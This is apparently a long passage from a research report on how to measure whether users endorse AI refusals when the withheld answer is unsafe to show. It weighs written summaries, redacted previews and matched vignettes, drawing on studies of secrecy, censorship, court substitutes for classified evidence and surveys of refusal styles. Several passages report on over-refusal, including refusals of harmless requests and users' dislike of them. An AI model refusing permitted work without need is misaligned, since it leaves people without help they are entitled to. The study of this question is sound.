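In the fasting case, suppose the plan mentioned that most patients at one supervised clinic had completed a ten-day fast safely. If a model shortened this to "the plan explained that ten-day fasts are safe", one user might think the plan reckless and another might think they had missed good news. A person should therefore compare each AI-written summary with the full answer, though this means that using AI saves less work. Researchers can also set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. In the experiments, this cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7.

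### Knowing that someone is hiding the rest

Ruth will know that the researchers are keeping the full plan from her, and this may affect how she reads the summary. The closest research concerns government secrets.

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on US foreign policy. In one, people gave more weight to secret information than to public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, people rated government documents as higher in quality when the documents were secret. Owen might likewise assume that the hidden tracking instructions were better than anything he could find himself, which would make him less likely to endorse the refusal.

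But partial secrecy can also reassure people. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) studies unnamed officials who selectively reveal foreign policy secrets. In two survey experiments on nationally representative samples, people supported a government's covert action more when messages about it came from unnamed officials than when they could attribute the messages to a source. This was because they inferred that the policy had succeeded, not because of party loyalty. An anonymous line such as "safety staff reviewed the answer and judged it dangerous" might similarly lead users to assume that the refusal had protected them.

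These two effects would push the endorsement rate in opposite directions, and experiments on foreign policy can't show which would be stronger for AI refusals. Researchers can at least avoid the anonymous reassurance by telling users who wrote and checked the summary.

Information about consequences may matter more than secrecy. Myrick's *Why So Secretive?* reports three survey experiments on US covert action. When people didn't know how an operation had turned out, secrecy significantly reduced their support for it. Once they knew the outcome, it largely determined their judgement. In the detailed summary of the fasting plan, the doctor's forecast that a few people would need hospital treatment could likewise outweigh everything else Ruth reads, including any objection she has to the system deciding for her. The researchers should take the most care over the sentence giving that forecast,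 which is also the one that relies most on a single expert's guess.

### The test that US courts apply

American courts have long had to decide whether a summary can replace a text someone isn't allowed to read. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, the government can ask to replace classified evidence in a criminal trial with a summary, or with a statement admitting the facts that the evidence would tend to prove. The US Code (2010) requires the court to agree if the replacement gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the evidence would.

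The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Sedaghaty* (2013) shows how a summary can fail. Pete Seda was on trial for tax fraud, and prosecutors argued that he had covered up a donation meant for fighters in Chechnya. He said that, as far as he knew, the money was for humanitarian relief. The government offered a two-sentence summary of secret information that it admitted would help him. According to the first sentence, the government had "obtained information" that a charity worker named Al-Sanad passed the money to a representative of a man linked to the fighters. The second sentence was that Al-Sanad "has claimed" the money was for needy families.

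The judges read the secret file and rejected the summary. Its wording presented the damaging part as fact and cast doubt on the helpful part. They were more concerned that it left out other information that would have helped Seda. They saw no sign of bad faith, but thought the government had looked too narrowly at the issues it considered relevant.

Seda's lawyers had objected to the summary before the trial, but they couldn't propose better wording because they didn't know what was in the file. Ruth might likewise suspect that a summary was unfair to the plan, but she couldn't point to what was missing.

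Under an equivalent test for refusals, the summary would have to give the user substantially the same ability as the full answer to judge whether the refusal was right for them. Like the legal test, this doesn't require the summary to match the original in every detail, but someone would have to read both texts on the user's behalf.

The courts' test needs two changes before researchers can use it. In *U.S. v. Libby*, the court quoted a Senate report on the Act's principle that secrecy should not leave the defendant worse off. This principle guards only against summaries that disadvantage the defendant. A study of refused users also has to guard against summaries that make the withheld answer look too good, since these would understate endorsement.

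The other difference is that a criminal charge largely determines which facts matter, whereas users may care about things the researchers never thought of. In the Sedaghaty case, the defence gave the judges an outline of its arguments so they would know what to look for in the secret file. Ruth could do the same by writing down, before she sees the summary, what would change her mind about the refusal. If she writes "whether it would have told me when to stop", an independent reader can check that the summary covers this accurately. When no safe summary can pass the test, the researchers should leave that refusal out of the estimate and report how many refusals they excluded.

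### When the refusing company writes the summary

The company that built the AI system is the easiest author to find, because it can generate the answer and already employs people who handle dangerous text. It also benefits from a high endorsement rate. It doesn't have to lie to get one, as two accurate descriptions of the fasting plan show:

- "The answer gave day-by-day instructions for going ten days without food and mentioned doctors only once."
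- "The answer set out a structured fast, with guidance on drinking, reasons to stop and a recommendation to see a doctor."

People often slant summaries of work they have a stake in. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 reports of heart trials whose main results were not statistically significant, and found spin in the conclusions of 48% of the abstracts. So professional norms and the prospect of expert readers aren't enough to prevent slant, though this doesn't prove that self-interest caused it.

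A company that regularly publishes reassuring descriptions of its withheld answers might also, over time, make users more accepting of refusals in general, including ones they would reject if they could read the answers. Banka and Quinn (2018) describe a similar effect in government, arguing that partial official secrecy helped to make the US programme of targeted killing seem normal.

The obvious remedy is to have someone independent write the summary. The law professor Deeks (2020) describes "secrecy surrogates", who have the ability and incentives to challenge the US executive without revealing its secrets. Researchers would need a writer who can be trusted with the answer and loses nothing if users reject the refusal. A contractor who hopes for more work from the company can be trusted with the answer but may lose that work if users reject the refusal. An honest summary is still misleading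 if the company hand-picked the answer, so the writer should also receive the answer from someone other than the company, or at least be able to generate it again.

Even independent authors have opinions, so researchers could commission two opposed summaries, one making the strongest accurate case for refusing and the other making the strongest accurate case for answering. Users can read both in random order, or researchers can show each user only one, chosen at random, to measure how much the wording matters. If 75% endorse the refusal after the first summary and 50% after the second, wording alone can move the result by 25 percentage points, and reporting only one of those figures would be seriously misleading. The endorsement rate under full disclosure could still fall outside that range, because both authors may have left out the same important fact.

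Reviewers who don't know who wrote the summary can catch some of those omissions by reading the full answer, then the summary, and listing anything missing that might change a user's verdict. Asking them only whether the summary is slanted would be less reliable because, as *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* notes, it isn't always easy to distinguish slant from balanced reporting. It would be more informative to give one group of reviewers the summary and another the full answer, and ask both the same factual questions, such as whether the plan included instructions on when to stop. If only the second group can answer a question, the summary left out that information.

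Careful checking is slow. In *United States v. Rosen*, the court had held eleven days of hearings on redactions and substitutes for secret evidence, and the judge thought more might be needed. Spending anything close to that long on each summary would be impractical in a study of 200 refusals. Researchers could instead review every summary quickly, check a random sample of 20 thoroughly, and publish how many of the 20 failed the thorough check.

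## Showing the answer with parts removed

A redacted preview shows Owen the real tracking instructions with the dangerous parts removed, so he can see for himself how long, careful and competent the answer was instead of relying on somebody else's summary. He can also see that someone has hidden part of it, and his guess about the hidden part may influence his verdict more than anything he reads.

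### Making a redacted preview

Someone reads the full answer and marks every passage that a person could act on. They remove those passages, reread the rest for clues, and show what remains to the user. (The proposal to publish research on H5N1 bird flu without its methods rested on the same idea.)

The preview keeps details that a summary loses. Owen can see how long the answer was, whether it was chatty or businesslike, and whether it went through the task in order. He can also see a warning about the law and judge whether it was serious or a formality.

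The person who makes the preview can still slant it. If they leave in every warning and black out everything else, the answer will look more responsible than it is. An independent person should choose the cuts, or at least check them against the full answer.

The researchers also have to decide how to mark the gaps. Here are four treatments of the same two invented sentences:

| Treatment | What Owen reads | What he can tell about the missing words |
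|---|---|---|
| Black boxes | "The quickest method is to ██████████. Your partner won't notice unless they ██████." | Where they were and roughly how many |
| Blurring | The same sentences, with the missing words smeared | The same, and perhaps the outlines of some words |
| Silent deletion | "There is a quick method. Your partner probably won't notice." | Nothing, not even that they existed |
| Labels | "The quickest method is to [name of a method]. Your partner won't notice unless they [a check that reveals the tracking]." | What kind of information they gave |

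If the researchers cut parts of the answer without telling Owen, they avoid making him suspicious, but they mislead him. The answer looks vague, so he may conclude that the refusal kept nothing useful from him and protected nobody. If they tell him that they cut something, he will wonder what it was, and he won't know where the cuts are.

Labels are probably the best choice for most answers, because they tell the user what kind of content a box hides without revealing it. But each label is a short summary, so its wording matters for the same reasons a summary's does. "[A method that works on most phones]" and "[a method that is illegal in many countries]" could both accurately describe the same hidden text.

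Even a well-labelled preview can mislead Owen about whether the instructions were correct. AI systems can write wrong instructions as fluently as right ones. If the visible text is confident and well organised, he may assume the hidden steps would have worked.

Redaction also works badly when the danger comes from an omission. Ruth's fasting plan left out some of the most serious reasons to stop, and blacking out parts of it wouldn't reveal that, so the list would look complete to her. She would need a doctor's note beside the list, which would be something like the detailed summary again. Redaction doesn't work at all for the student who wanted a recruiting speech, because the persuasion runs through the whole text.

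### What black boxes do on their own

Redacting a document removes information and also shows readers that someone is hiding something. *Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2016) studied the second effect alone by adding black boxes to blank spaces in government documents, so everyone could read the same words.

The documents were about TWA Flight 800, which exploded soon after leaving New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel vapour had ignited in a tank. Conspiracy theorists claim that the US Navy accidentally hit the plane with a missile and that the government covered it up.

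Study 1 recruited 2,524 people from Mechanical Turk, who first read a short article describing both explanations. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups. One group read three documents supporting the official account: a radio transcript, a summary of the radar evidence and the investigators' conclusions. Another read the same documents with black boxes added. The control group read old recipes. Everyone then rated how likely five statements about the crash were. Each person's average score could range from 1 to 6, with higher scores indicating stronger belief in the conspiracy.

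Study 1 didn't explain the boxes, and that might have made people more suspicious. For Study 2, Nyhan and colleagues recruited 2,515 new people and told those in the redacted group that the government had removed details that would threaten aviation safety and national security.

| Group | Study 1: mean score | Study 1: above the midpoint | Study 2: mean score | Study 2: above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
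| Recipes (control) | 2.60 | 26% | 2.64 | 29% |
| Documents without boxes | 2.32 | 18% | 2.35 | 20% |
| Documents with boxes | 2.52 | 24% | 2.50 | 24% |

In Study 1, people who read the documents without boxes believed the conspiracy theory less than the control group did. Adding the boxes removed most of this effect, and people who saw them did not differ significantly from the control group. Both groups of readers spent a little under five minutes on the documents, so those who saw the boxes hadn't simply skipped the text. The boxes' effect was also no stronger among people already inclined to believe in conspiracies, so it doesn't seem to be limited to unusually suspicious readers.

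In Study 2, the documents with boxes reduced belief compared with the recipes, but by less than the documents without boxes. The gap between the two versions was 0.15 points, down from 0.20 in Study 1. This change can't confidently be attributed to the stated reason, because the difference between the gaps is well within what chance could produce and the studies took place more than a year apart. Study 2 does show that the effect persists when a plausible reason is given.

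It's hard to say how large the effect would be for refused users. Nyhan and colleagues expect real redactions to have a stronger effect than their empty boxes, because real ones also remove information. But their participants had just read that some people suspected a government cover-up, which may have primed them to see the boxes as evidence of one. Owen wouldn't have read anything similar about the AI company.

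Researchers could separate the effect of seeing boxes from the effect of losing information by testing three versions of an answer that is safe to show in full. One version would be the complete text, another would add boxes over blank space, and the third would have boxes over real words. If 60% of users endorsed the refusal after reading the complete text, 66% after seeing the empty boxes and 50% after seeing the boxes over real words, the sight of the boxes would have added 6 percentage points and the missing information would have taken away 16, giving a substitution error of −10. This result would suggest working on the labels, because the missing information had the larger effect. If the empty boxes had caused most of the error, a better explanation of why the boxes are there might help more.

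### Secrecy and the appeal of forbidden text

Boxes over the removed parts may also make people think more highly of an answer, as secrecy did in experiments by Travers and colleagues. The researchers describe two of those experiments in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, published in The New York Times.

In one experiment, people read two real policy papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on whether the United States should stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers randomly chose one paper to describe as formerly classified and described the other as always public. Whichever paper was called classified, most people thought it was more accurate and better reasoned. They could read both papers in full, so the label changed their opinion of text they could see. The visible parts of a redacted preview might likewise seem more expert than they would in an ordinary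 answer.

In the other test, people read a 1978 memo by members of the US National Security Council about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Those who believed the memo had been secret found it more useful and thought the council's actions based on it were wiser. So even if secrecy makes the hidden instructions seem better to Owen, it might also increase his trust in the people who read them and decided that he shouldn't.

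Owen may also want the instructions more just because he can't have them. Psychologists call this reactance, the urge people feel to get back a freedom that someone has taken away or threatened to take away. Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975), in *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, tested this on 194 students who had come to hear a recorded speech. The experimenter told most of them that they would not hear it because an outside group had objected.

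The researchers varied three things:

- **The speech** argued either that police should never be allowed on campus, which students generally opposed, or that mixed dormitories were good for university life, which they generally favoured.
- **The censor** was either the campus YM-YWCA, which students liked, or the John Birch Society, a right-wing group they disliked.
- **The censor's expertise** also differed. Some students heard that the group had just finished a two-year study of the subject, and the rest heard nothing about its knowledge.

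Censorship made students more interested in hearing the speech in seven of the eight combinations. On a scale from 1 (very much) to 21 (very little), their average interest in those seven was between 4.8 and 5.9, compared with 10.5 for students who still expected to hear the dormitory speech. Students in the censorship groups also tended to move towards the speech's position, although they never heard its arguments.

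The exception was when a censor that students liked, and that had studied the subject, blocked a speech they already disagreed with. These students averaged 13.9 and wanted to hear the speech less than students who did not know of any censorship.

Worchel and colleagues also describe an experiment published by Worchel and Arnold in 1973. Censorship again made students want to hear a speech more, whether or not they liked the censor. But when the experimenter said he would ignore the censor and play the speech anyway, students who liked the censor became less interested in hearing it. They seem to have been able to take the censor's side once they were free to listen. A redacted preview never gives Owen that freedom, so reactance may be harder to overcome.

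If refused users react like these students, boxes could make them disagree more about the refusal. A user who has come to think that tracking his partner was wrong, and who respects the researchers, resembles the students in the exception, so the boxes may strengthen his support for the refusal. A user who still suspects his partner may want the instructions even more and become angrier that he didn't get them. This is only a guess, because the experiments are 50 years old and wanting to hear a speech is different from thinking that someone was wrong to withhold it.

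The evidence on whether an explanation helps is mixed. Students in the exceptional group thought no better of their censor's reason than did students who heard nothing about the same censor's expertise, yet the two groups reacted in nearly opposite ways. Worchel and colleagues inferred that justifying censorship would not change how people respond to it. But a later survey experiment, *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, found that the stated reason affected how legitimate secrecy seemed. People generally disliked secret negotiations, but they were more willing to accept them to protect sensitive information than to spare a government criticism at home.

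An explanation of the boxes in Owen's preview should therefore be specific and unrelated to the company's reputation. For example, "These words would help someone follow another person without their knowledge" is better than "removed for safety reasons".

### Why the error has no fixed direction

Owen might think the boxes hide an ingenious method and resent the refusal. Or he might think they hide something alarming and be relieved he never read it. He might also suspect the company is covering up how harmless the answer was, in which case he would probably reject the refusal and distrust the study too.

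Small details of the preview could decide which of these he believes. A single short box after "The quickest method is to" looks like it hides a clever trick, while an almost entirely black page looks either dangerous or evasive. The wording of the original refusal also affects what he believes.

Researchers therefore can't correct for redaction by adding or subtracting a standard amount. They can't start from the 6-point difference between the boxed and unboxed documents in Study 1 either, because it measures belief in a cover-up, and a study of refusals would also have to account for users who think the hidden text was valuable or dangerous.

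Researchers can ask users what they think the boxes hid, but should wait until after the verdict so that the question doesn't prompt speculation beforehand. Someone who has read the full answer can then compare the guesses with the real text. If many of the users who rejected the refusal thought the boxes hid a foolproof method, and the real method often failed, the study has probably understated endorsement. Researchers can't use the guesses to measure the exact size of the error, partly because people may invent a theory about the boxes to justify a verdict they reached for other reasons.

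### Covering an answer that is only distressing

The man who asked what happened to his brother's body in a car crash needs a different kind of preview, because he is the only person the answer could hurt. The closest evidence comes from content moderators, who check violent and sexual images for social media companies and sometimes suffer lasting psychological harm from the work.

Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, asked people on Mechanical Turk to sort images into sexual, graphic and safe ones. Some saw the images normally, and others saw them through a medium or strong blur that they couldn't change. Three more groups started with a strong blur. One could reduce it with a slider, another could click to clear small areas permanently, and the third could clear them temporarily by hovering the mouse over them.

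| Version | Accuracy compared with no blur, in percentage points | Share who said the work would burn them out |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | −11.5 | 32% |
| Strong blur, fixed | −26.9 | 16% |
| Slider | −4.5 | 36% |
| Click to clear | −1.6 | 46% |
| Hover to clear | +0.4 | 21% |

A strong fixed blur made the work seem less draining but made people much less accurate. Hovering was the best compromise because it left accuracy unchanged, and people who used it scored significantly lower on emotional exhaustion than those who saw unblurred images. The benefits are less certain than the effects on accuracy, because the groups did not differ significantly in comfort or in their overall balance of good and bad feelings. Each person also saw only nine images and had to imagine doing the job all day.

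Das and colleagues also describe a study by Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), who tested altered images on Google's own moderators. Greyscale improved the moderators' mood, and they still flagged the most violent material effectively, but blurring irritated them.

These methods don't transfer directly to text. A written account has no colour to remove, and a blurred sentence is unreadable. Hiding the details might not spare the man distress, because he could imagine something worse than what happened.

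Hovering is useful because it gives people control. Das and colleagues note that knowing you have control can reduce the emotional strain, whether or not you use it. The researchers could cover each sentence of the account with a label, such as "how quickly he died", and let the man uncover as many as he wants. They couldn't offer Owen the same choice, because he would uncover the instructions.

Letting users choose whether to uncover the removed parts complicates the results, because those who read everything may differ from those who don't. Suppose 30 of 100 users uncover nothing and 27 of them endorse the refusal, while 35 of the 70 who read on endorse it. The endorsement rate is 62%, but it falls to 50% if the researchers drop the 30 users who didn't read the answer. Yet a user who knows roughly what the answer contains and chooses not to read it has given fairly good evidence that the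 refusal was right for them.

The covers may also tempt people to read things they would otherwise have left alone, much as censorship made students more eager to hear a speech. The researchers should ask participants afterwards whether they wish they had stopped sooner. A person who regrets reading the account may endorse the refusal for that reason, and the researchers should not treat this as a flaw in the measurement. But reading it still harmed that person, so the labels should make clear what kind of detail each sentence contains, so that nobody uncovers one just to find out.

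### Reconstructing the missing parts

For an answer like Owen's, a preview is dangerous if he can work out what the boxes hide. The surrounding text always gives some clues. The grammar of a sentence restricts what can fill the gap, the size of the box limits how long the hidden text can be, and a later passage may refer to what was hidden. Someone who knows the subject needs fewer clues. If Owen can narrow the hidden method down to four possibilities, the box does very little to protect his partner, because he can try all four.

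Language models make reconstruction easier. Developers train them largely by having them predict missing or upcoming text, so they are well suited to filling gaps. Owen doesn't need to know anything about phones if he can paste the preview into a model and have it fill in the missing parts.

Researchers can make the hidden material harder to recover by making every box the same size, removing whole sentences instead of single words, and deleting later references to the material. They should also remove the hidden words from the file, because a black box drawn over digital text can leave the text underneath. Everyone should see the same version of the preview, because participants whose copies have different gaps may be able to complete the text by comparing them. The same risk arises if researchers generate several answers to one request and redact each separately, or give some users a preview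 and others a detailed summary.

The leak check for summaries also works here, with language models added to the human testers. For example, if a model named the hidden method in 30 of 100 attempts from the request alone and in 70 of 100 from the preview, the preview would give away far too much. If the counts were 70 and 71, the preview would add almost nothing to what the model could already supply.

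If a model refuses to attempt the reconstruction, the preview may still be unsafe. The researchers need a model that will attempt it, and they need to run it somewhere that keeps the text private. A preview that no model can complete today may be easy to complete in two years, and by then a participant may have posted a photograph of it online.

Each precaution also makes the preview less useful. Boxes of equal size hide how long the missing passages were. Cutting whole sentences hides how the answer fitted together, and deleting later references can make a competent answer look disjointed. If the tracking instructions pass the check only when most of the page is blacked out, Owen would learn more from a good summary.

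## Asking about a matched case instead

Somebody has to handle the dangerous answer to make a summary or a redacted preview of it. Researchers can avoid this by asking about a different request whose answer they can show in full. Instead of asking Owen about the phone-tracking instructions, they could tell him about a man who asks how to see what his girlfriend has been watching on their shared streaming account. The AI system declines, citing her privacy. Owen reads the refusal and then the withheld answer, which is to open the account settings and look at the viewing history. The researchers then ask him whether the refusal was right.

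Owen can read this answer in full, so he doesn't have to guess at redacted passages or trust a summary. The researchers can also tell him everything about the study when it ends. But he has judged a refusal given to someone else, and the researchers have to show that his judgment is evidence of how he would judge his own.

### Three ways to match a case

Researchers can ask refused users about a similar request, ask other people to play the part of a refused user, or ask people to judge a refusal as outside observers.

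Ruth's similar request might be for a ten-day plan for giving up sugar. The system refuses, and she then reads the withheld plan and gives her verdict. Her motive may be much the same if she wants quick results from both plans, but the stakes are different because giving up sugar is very unlikely to put her in hospital.

In a role play, someone who has never wanted to fast reads Ruth's request and her reasons, and answers as if they were her. The researchers can use her exact request. They still can't show the real plan, and they can't give the player Ruth's wish to fast. (An AI model could also play Ruth, which raises problems of its own.)

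An outside judge reads about Ruth and says whether the refusal was right for her, without pretending to be her. The judge can weigh her reasons against the danger more calmly than she can. But Ruth might disagree, and the test is meant to find out whether she endorses the refusal.

| | Similar request | Role play | Judging from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | The refused user | Somebody else | Somebody else |
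| Motive | Real, but perhaps weaker | Assigned | Described |
| Topic | Close | The same request, with a safer answer | The same request, with a safer answer |
| Stakes | Real but low | Imagined | Imagined, and someone else's |
| What the person judges | "Was it right for me?" | "Would it be right for me if I were her?" | "Was it right for her?" |

Asking the wrong people and asking about the wrong case can both cause errors, and one error can hide the other. Suppose 60% of refused users would endorse a refusal after full disclosure. Researchers put a matched vignette to members of the public instead, and 50% of them endorse the refusal in it. If the researchers had put the same vignette to the refused users, only 35% would have endorsed it. The substitution error then has two parts:

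(50 − 35) + (35 − 60) = 15 − 25 = −10 percentage points

Asking the public instead of refused users raised the endorsement rate by 15 points, and asking about a different case lowered it by 25. Researchers can measure the effect of asking the public by giving the vignette to both groups. They can't measure the effect of changing the case when the withheld answer is dangerous, because they would have to show users the full answer.

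### Playing the part of a refused user

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to play users with benign or malicious motives. They wrote one motive of each kind for each of 20 neutrally worded requests. One request was for the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone. The benign motive was to help a relative get back family photos and messages, and the malicious one was to expose private conversations on somebody else's phone, which is close to what Owen had in mind.

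GPT-4o wrote five replies to each request:

- **Direct refusal** declined and said nothing more.
- **Refusal with an explanation** gave a reason.
- **Redirection** declined but offered related information.
- **Partial compliance** gave only general information and didn't mention leaving anything out.
- **Full compliance** answered the request completely.

Each participant made one request with a benign motive and one with a malicious motive to each of four chatbots. For one group of participants, the chatbots fully answered the benign requests and gave one of the other four replies to the malicious ones. For the other group, they did the reverse. Participants rated each reply on several scales from 1 to 7 right after reading it, which gave 3,840 sets of ratings. The averages below are calculated from the paper's regression results.

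| Reply | Helpful | Ethically appropriate | Satisfying | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.4 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Redirection | 2.6 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.3 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 5.2 |

Participants liked full compliance best. Partial compliance came second on every scale and lowered satisfaction less than half as much as direct refusal did. The low ratings for direct refusals fit an earlier study of denial styles, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), which tested denials that cited a model's technical limits and denials that cited its rules. People found brief denials without a reason more frustrating and less appropriate than the other styles, and they generally appreciated being redirected to something else.

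Partial compliance may have scored well partly because participants didn't notice a refusal. GPT-4o was told to sound cooperative while staying vague. When participants rated how far the chatbot had complied, partial compliance scored only 1.3 points below full compliance, while a direct refusal scored 4.2 points below. If Ruth receives a vague overview of fasting and thinks the system had nothing more to offer, being satisfied with it doesn't mean she endorses a refusal. To find out whether she does, researchers would have to tell her that the system left something out, and she might then like the overview less.

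### Whether the reply changes people's standards

The type of reply explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the reply, while the motive explained 0.04%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models' behavior strongly shapes users' beliefs about how models should behave. If so, this is a serious problem for measuring endorsement, because a user's standard for judging a refusal would partly depend on having been refused.

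The evidence doesn't go that far. The survey asked how appropriate the chatbot's reply was, so it measured opinions of the reply. Someone who rates "I can't answer that" low and a full answer high may be applying the same standard to both. The survey also asked how far the chatbot should have complied or refused, given the motive. That question is much closer to endorsement, but the researchers mainly used the answers to it to predict the other ratings.

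The tiny figure for motive is also misleading because it averages over all the replies. A malicious motive should make a refusal seem more appropriate and a full answer less appropriate, and these effects largely cancel out in the average. Summing the coefficients of another regression in the paper separates them. Participants with a malicious motive rated direct refusals about 1.1 points more appropriate than participants with a benign motive did, and full compliance about 0.3 points less appropriate. They took the motive into account even though they were only pretending to have it. The researchers interpret the same regression as showing that people with malicious motives react more negatively to refusals, but for direct refusals the summed coefficients point the other way.

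### A full answer with nothing harmful in it

Zheng and colleagues screened every reply to make sure it contained nothing harmful, so even "full compliance" with a malicious request never gave a participant a dangerous answer. A participant who supposedly wanted to start a fire to destroy evidence got the same kind of advice as one who was going camping.

The requests were also mild, such as how vaccines work and what the benefits of a balanced diet are. Most people who didn't know the motive would call a refusal of either one mistaken. Participants who preferred a full answer to these questions could easily want an AI system to withhold instructions for secretly tracking a partner. The experiment is good evidence about how to word a reply when the answer is harmless, but it can't show how many users would endorse a refusal that withheld dangerous information.

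The researchers also couldn't confirm that participants stayed in their roles. One malicious motive was collecting a family's history for blackmail. A participant given that motive might have answered as a blackmailer, as a decent person who disapproves of blackmail, or just to finish the survey. Even a participant who played the role well would not have Owen's suspicions or go home to his partner after the study.

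Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing players who have been in a similar position, such as people who have considered checking a partner's phone. They could also ask players to restate the motive in their own words before giving a verdict, and report results separately for those who can't. Ratings given straight after a reply measure satisfaction, so the timing also needs to change. A player could return a month later, but would have had no reason to think about the request in between.

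### When the system refuses because it doesn't know

Researchers can show the withheld answer freely if an AI system declines only because it doesn't know enough. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied such refusals with 599 people. Each participant read 18 general questions on subjects such as health and finance, with one reply to each. Some replies were true, some were false answers that the researchers got AI models to write, and some were refusals. Participants saw zero, two or four refusals, depending on their group. Some groups also saw a reason for the refusals, either that the system had found too little information or that the information conflicted.

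Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then with false answers, and least with refusals. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals on average, while true answers scored only about 0.75 points higher than false ones. When participants saw two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When participants saw four, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant.

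People preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers 0.82 points less accurate than the true ones. But they didn't necessarily know the answers were false. The average accuracy rating for all answers was 3.5, so the false ones must have scored about 3.1, slightly above the middle of the scale. Each participant saw only one reply to each question, so nobody judged a refusal after reading the answer it replaced.

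The conclusion that users object to refusals even when the alternative is a bad answer doesn't carry over to refusals made for safety, because the accuracy of the withheld answer matters differently there. When a system declines for lack of knowledge, users who learn that its answer would have been wrong have a reason to approve of the refusal. The same is true of Ruth's fasting plan, but if Owen learned that the tracking instructions were wrong, he would have a reason to think the refusal was unnecessary.

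Unlike "I don't know", which is about the system, a refusal that mentions a partner's privacy may also feel like an accusation to the user. Owen might reject it for that reason alone. Nahar and colleagues say future work should include safety-sensitive settings, where refusing may have different downsides.

Although participants disliked the individual refusals, their overall opinion of the AI system did not differ significantly between the five groups. A developer therefore can't infer from a good overall rating that users endorse the system's refusals.

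### Checking hypothetical answers against behaviour

A vignette is useful only if people judge invented cases much as they would judge real ones. Researchers have rarely been able to check this, but they had an unusually good opportunity in Switzerland, where some municipalities held secret ballots until 2003 on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Before each vote, voters received a leaflet describing the applicant, including their age, sex, education and country of origin.

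*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) recruited 1,979 Swiss citizens from these municipalities in 2014. Each participant made ten decisions about invented applicants. Some participants read a short paragraph about each applicant and others saw a table. Some saw one applicant at a time and others saw two together. The main analysis included only people who said they had voted in the real referendums.

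In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia had rejection rates about 15 to 19 percentage points higher than those of similar applicants from the Netherlands. The survey reproduced this pattern, even though people might be reluctant to reveal it. The most accurate design put two applicants side by side in a table and let participants accept or reject each one. On average, its estimates of each characteristic's effect were within 2 percentage points of the real effect.

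Answers to a more general question gave a very different impression. Washington Monthly's *Xenophobia and Citizenship in Switzerland* (2013) reports that 88% of Swiss voters said in a 2008 poll that country of origin should make no difference to these decisions. People may state their principles in answer to a general question but not follow them when they decide on a particular case. Researchers will therefore probably learn more by describing one refused request than by asking whether AI systems should refuse to give dangerous health advice.

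This is strong evidence for vignettes, but a study of refusals is unlikely to have such good conditions. The leaflets had told voters nearly everything they knew about an applicant, so the researchers could put the same facts in the survey. Researchers studying refusals would have no such list of what Ruth will consider when she looks back on hers. Yamamoto himself told MIT News that real decisions have components "that don't exist in surveys".

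The Swiss voters were also deciding about other people. They resemble someone who judges Ruth's refusal from outside, not Ruth herself.

And the researchers checked the effect of each characteristic, not the overall share of applicants that people would accept. A vignette study of refusals could correctly find that mentioning a doctor's warning raises endorsement by 10 percentage points, but be badly wrong about whether it rises from 40% to 50% or from 70% to 80%. Researchers could use vignettes to compare effects by describing two refusals side by side and varying how specific, new, correct and dangerous the withheld answers were. The results would suggest which of the four properties matters most to people, and so which one a summary most needs to convey.

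Genetic testing for Huntington's disease shows how far the overall share of people who say they would do something can be from the share who do it. Huntington's is an incurable brain disease, and the child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Before a genetic test existed, many people at risk said they would take one. According to *Protocol for stage 2 of the GaP study*, far fewer did once it became available. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 Years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, estimated that 17.4% of people at 50% risk in the UK took the test between 1994 and 2014, and *It's being part of the big picture* puts the figure for people at risk at roughly 15–26%.

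*Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* gives some reasons why people decline predictive genetic testing. They fear a bad result, worry about what it would mean for their children, or would rather not know. These feelings are easy to underestimate when the test is hypothetical. Someone playing Ruth may likewise be sure they would want to read the fasting plan, because nobody is offering it to them.

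The only wrong predictions came from people who said they intended to take the test and then didn't. If refused users are similar, researchers should put more trust in players who say they wouldn't want the withheld answer than in players who say they would. This is a weak basis for a rule, though, because the finding comes from one disease, and taking a test is an action, whereas endorsing a refusal is a judgement.

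### A case mild enough to show

The answer in a matched case has to be safe to show, and that may be why the refusal looks wrong. When Owen learns that the system wouldn't tell a man how to open a menu on his own streaming account, he'll probably think the refusal was ridiculous, and he may well be right. But the researchers can learn almost nothing from his verdict about whether he would endorse withholding the tracking instructions.

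Comparisons in which users see two models' replies have the same limitation, since both replies must be safe to read. Better matching doesn't remove it, because although the researchers can find a man of Owen's age with the same suspicions, they can't show the answer if his case is as dangerous as Owen's.

For refusals that protect the user, this will usually make the measured endorsement rate too low. Researchers might try to correct for this by extending the trend from milder cases. Suppose experts grade the danger of each answer from 1 to 10, and researchers can safely show answers only up to grade 3. If the endorsement rates are 20% at grade 1, 30% at grade 2 and 40% at grade 3, a straight line through these points reaches 90% at grade 8. But the same three points are also consistent with endorsement levelling off at 50%, or jumping at the grade where people realise that someone might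 die.

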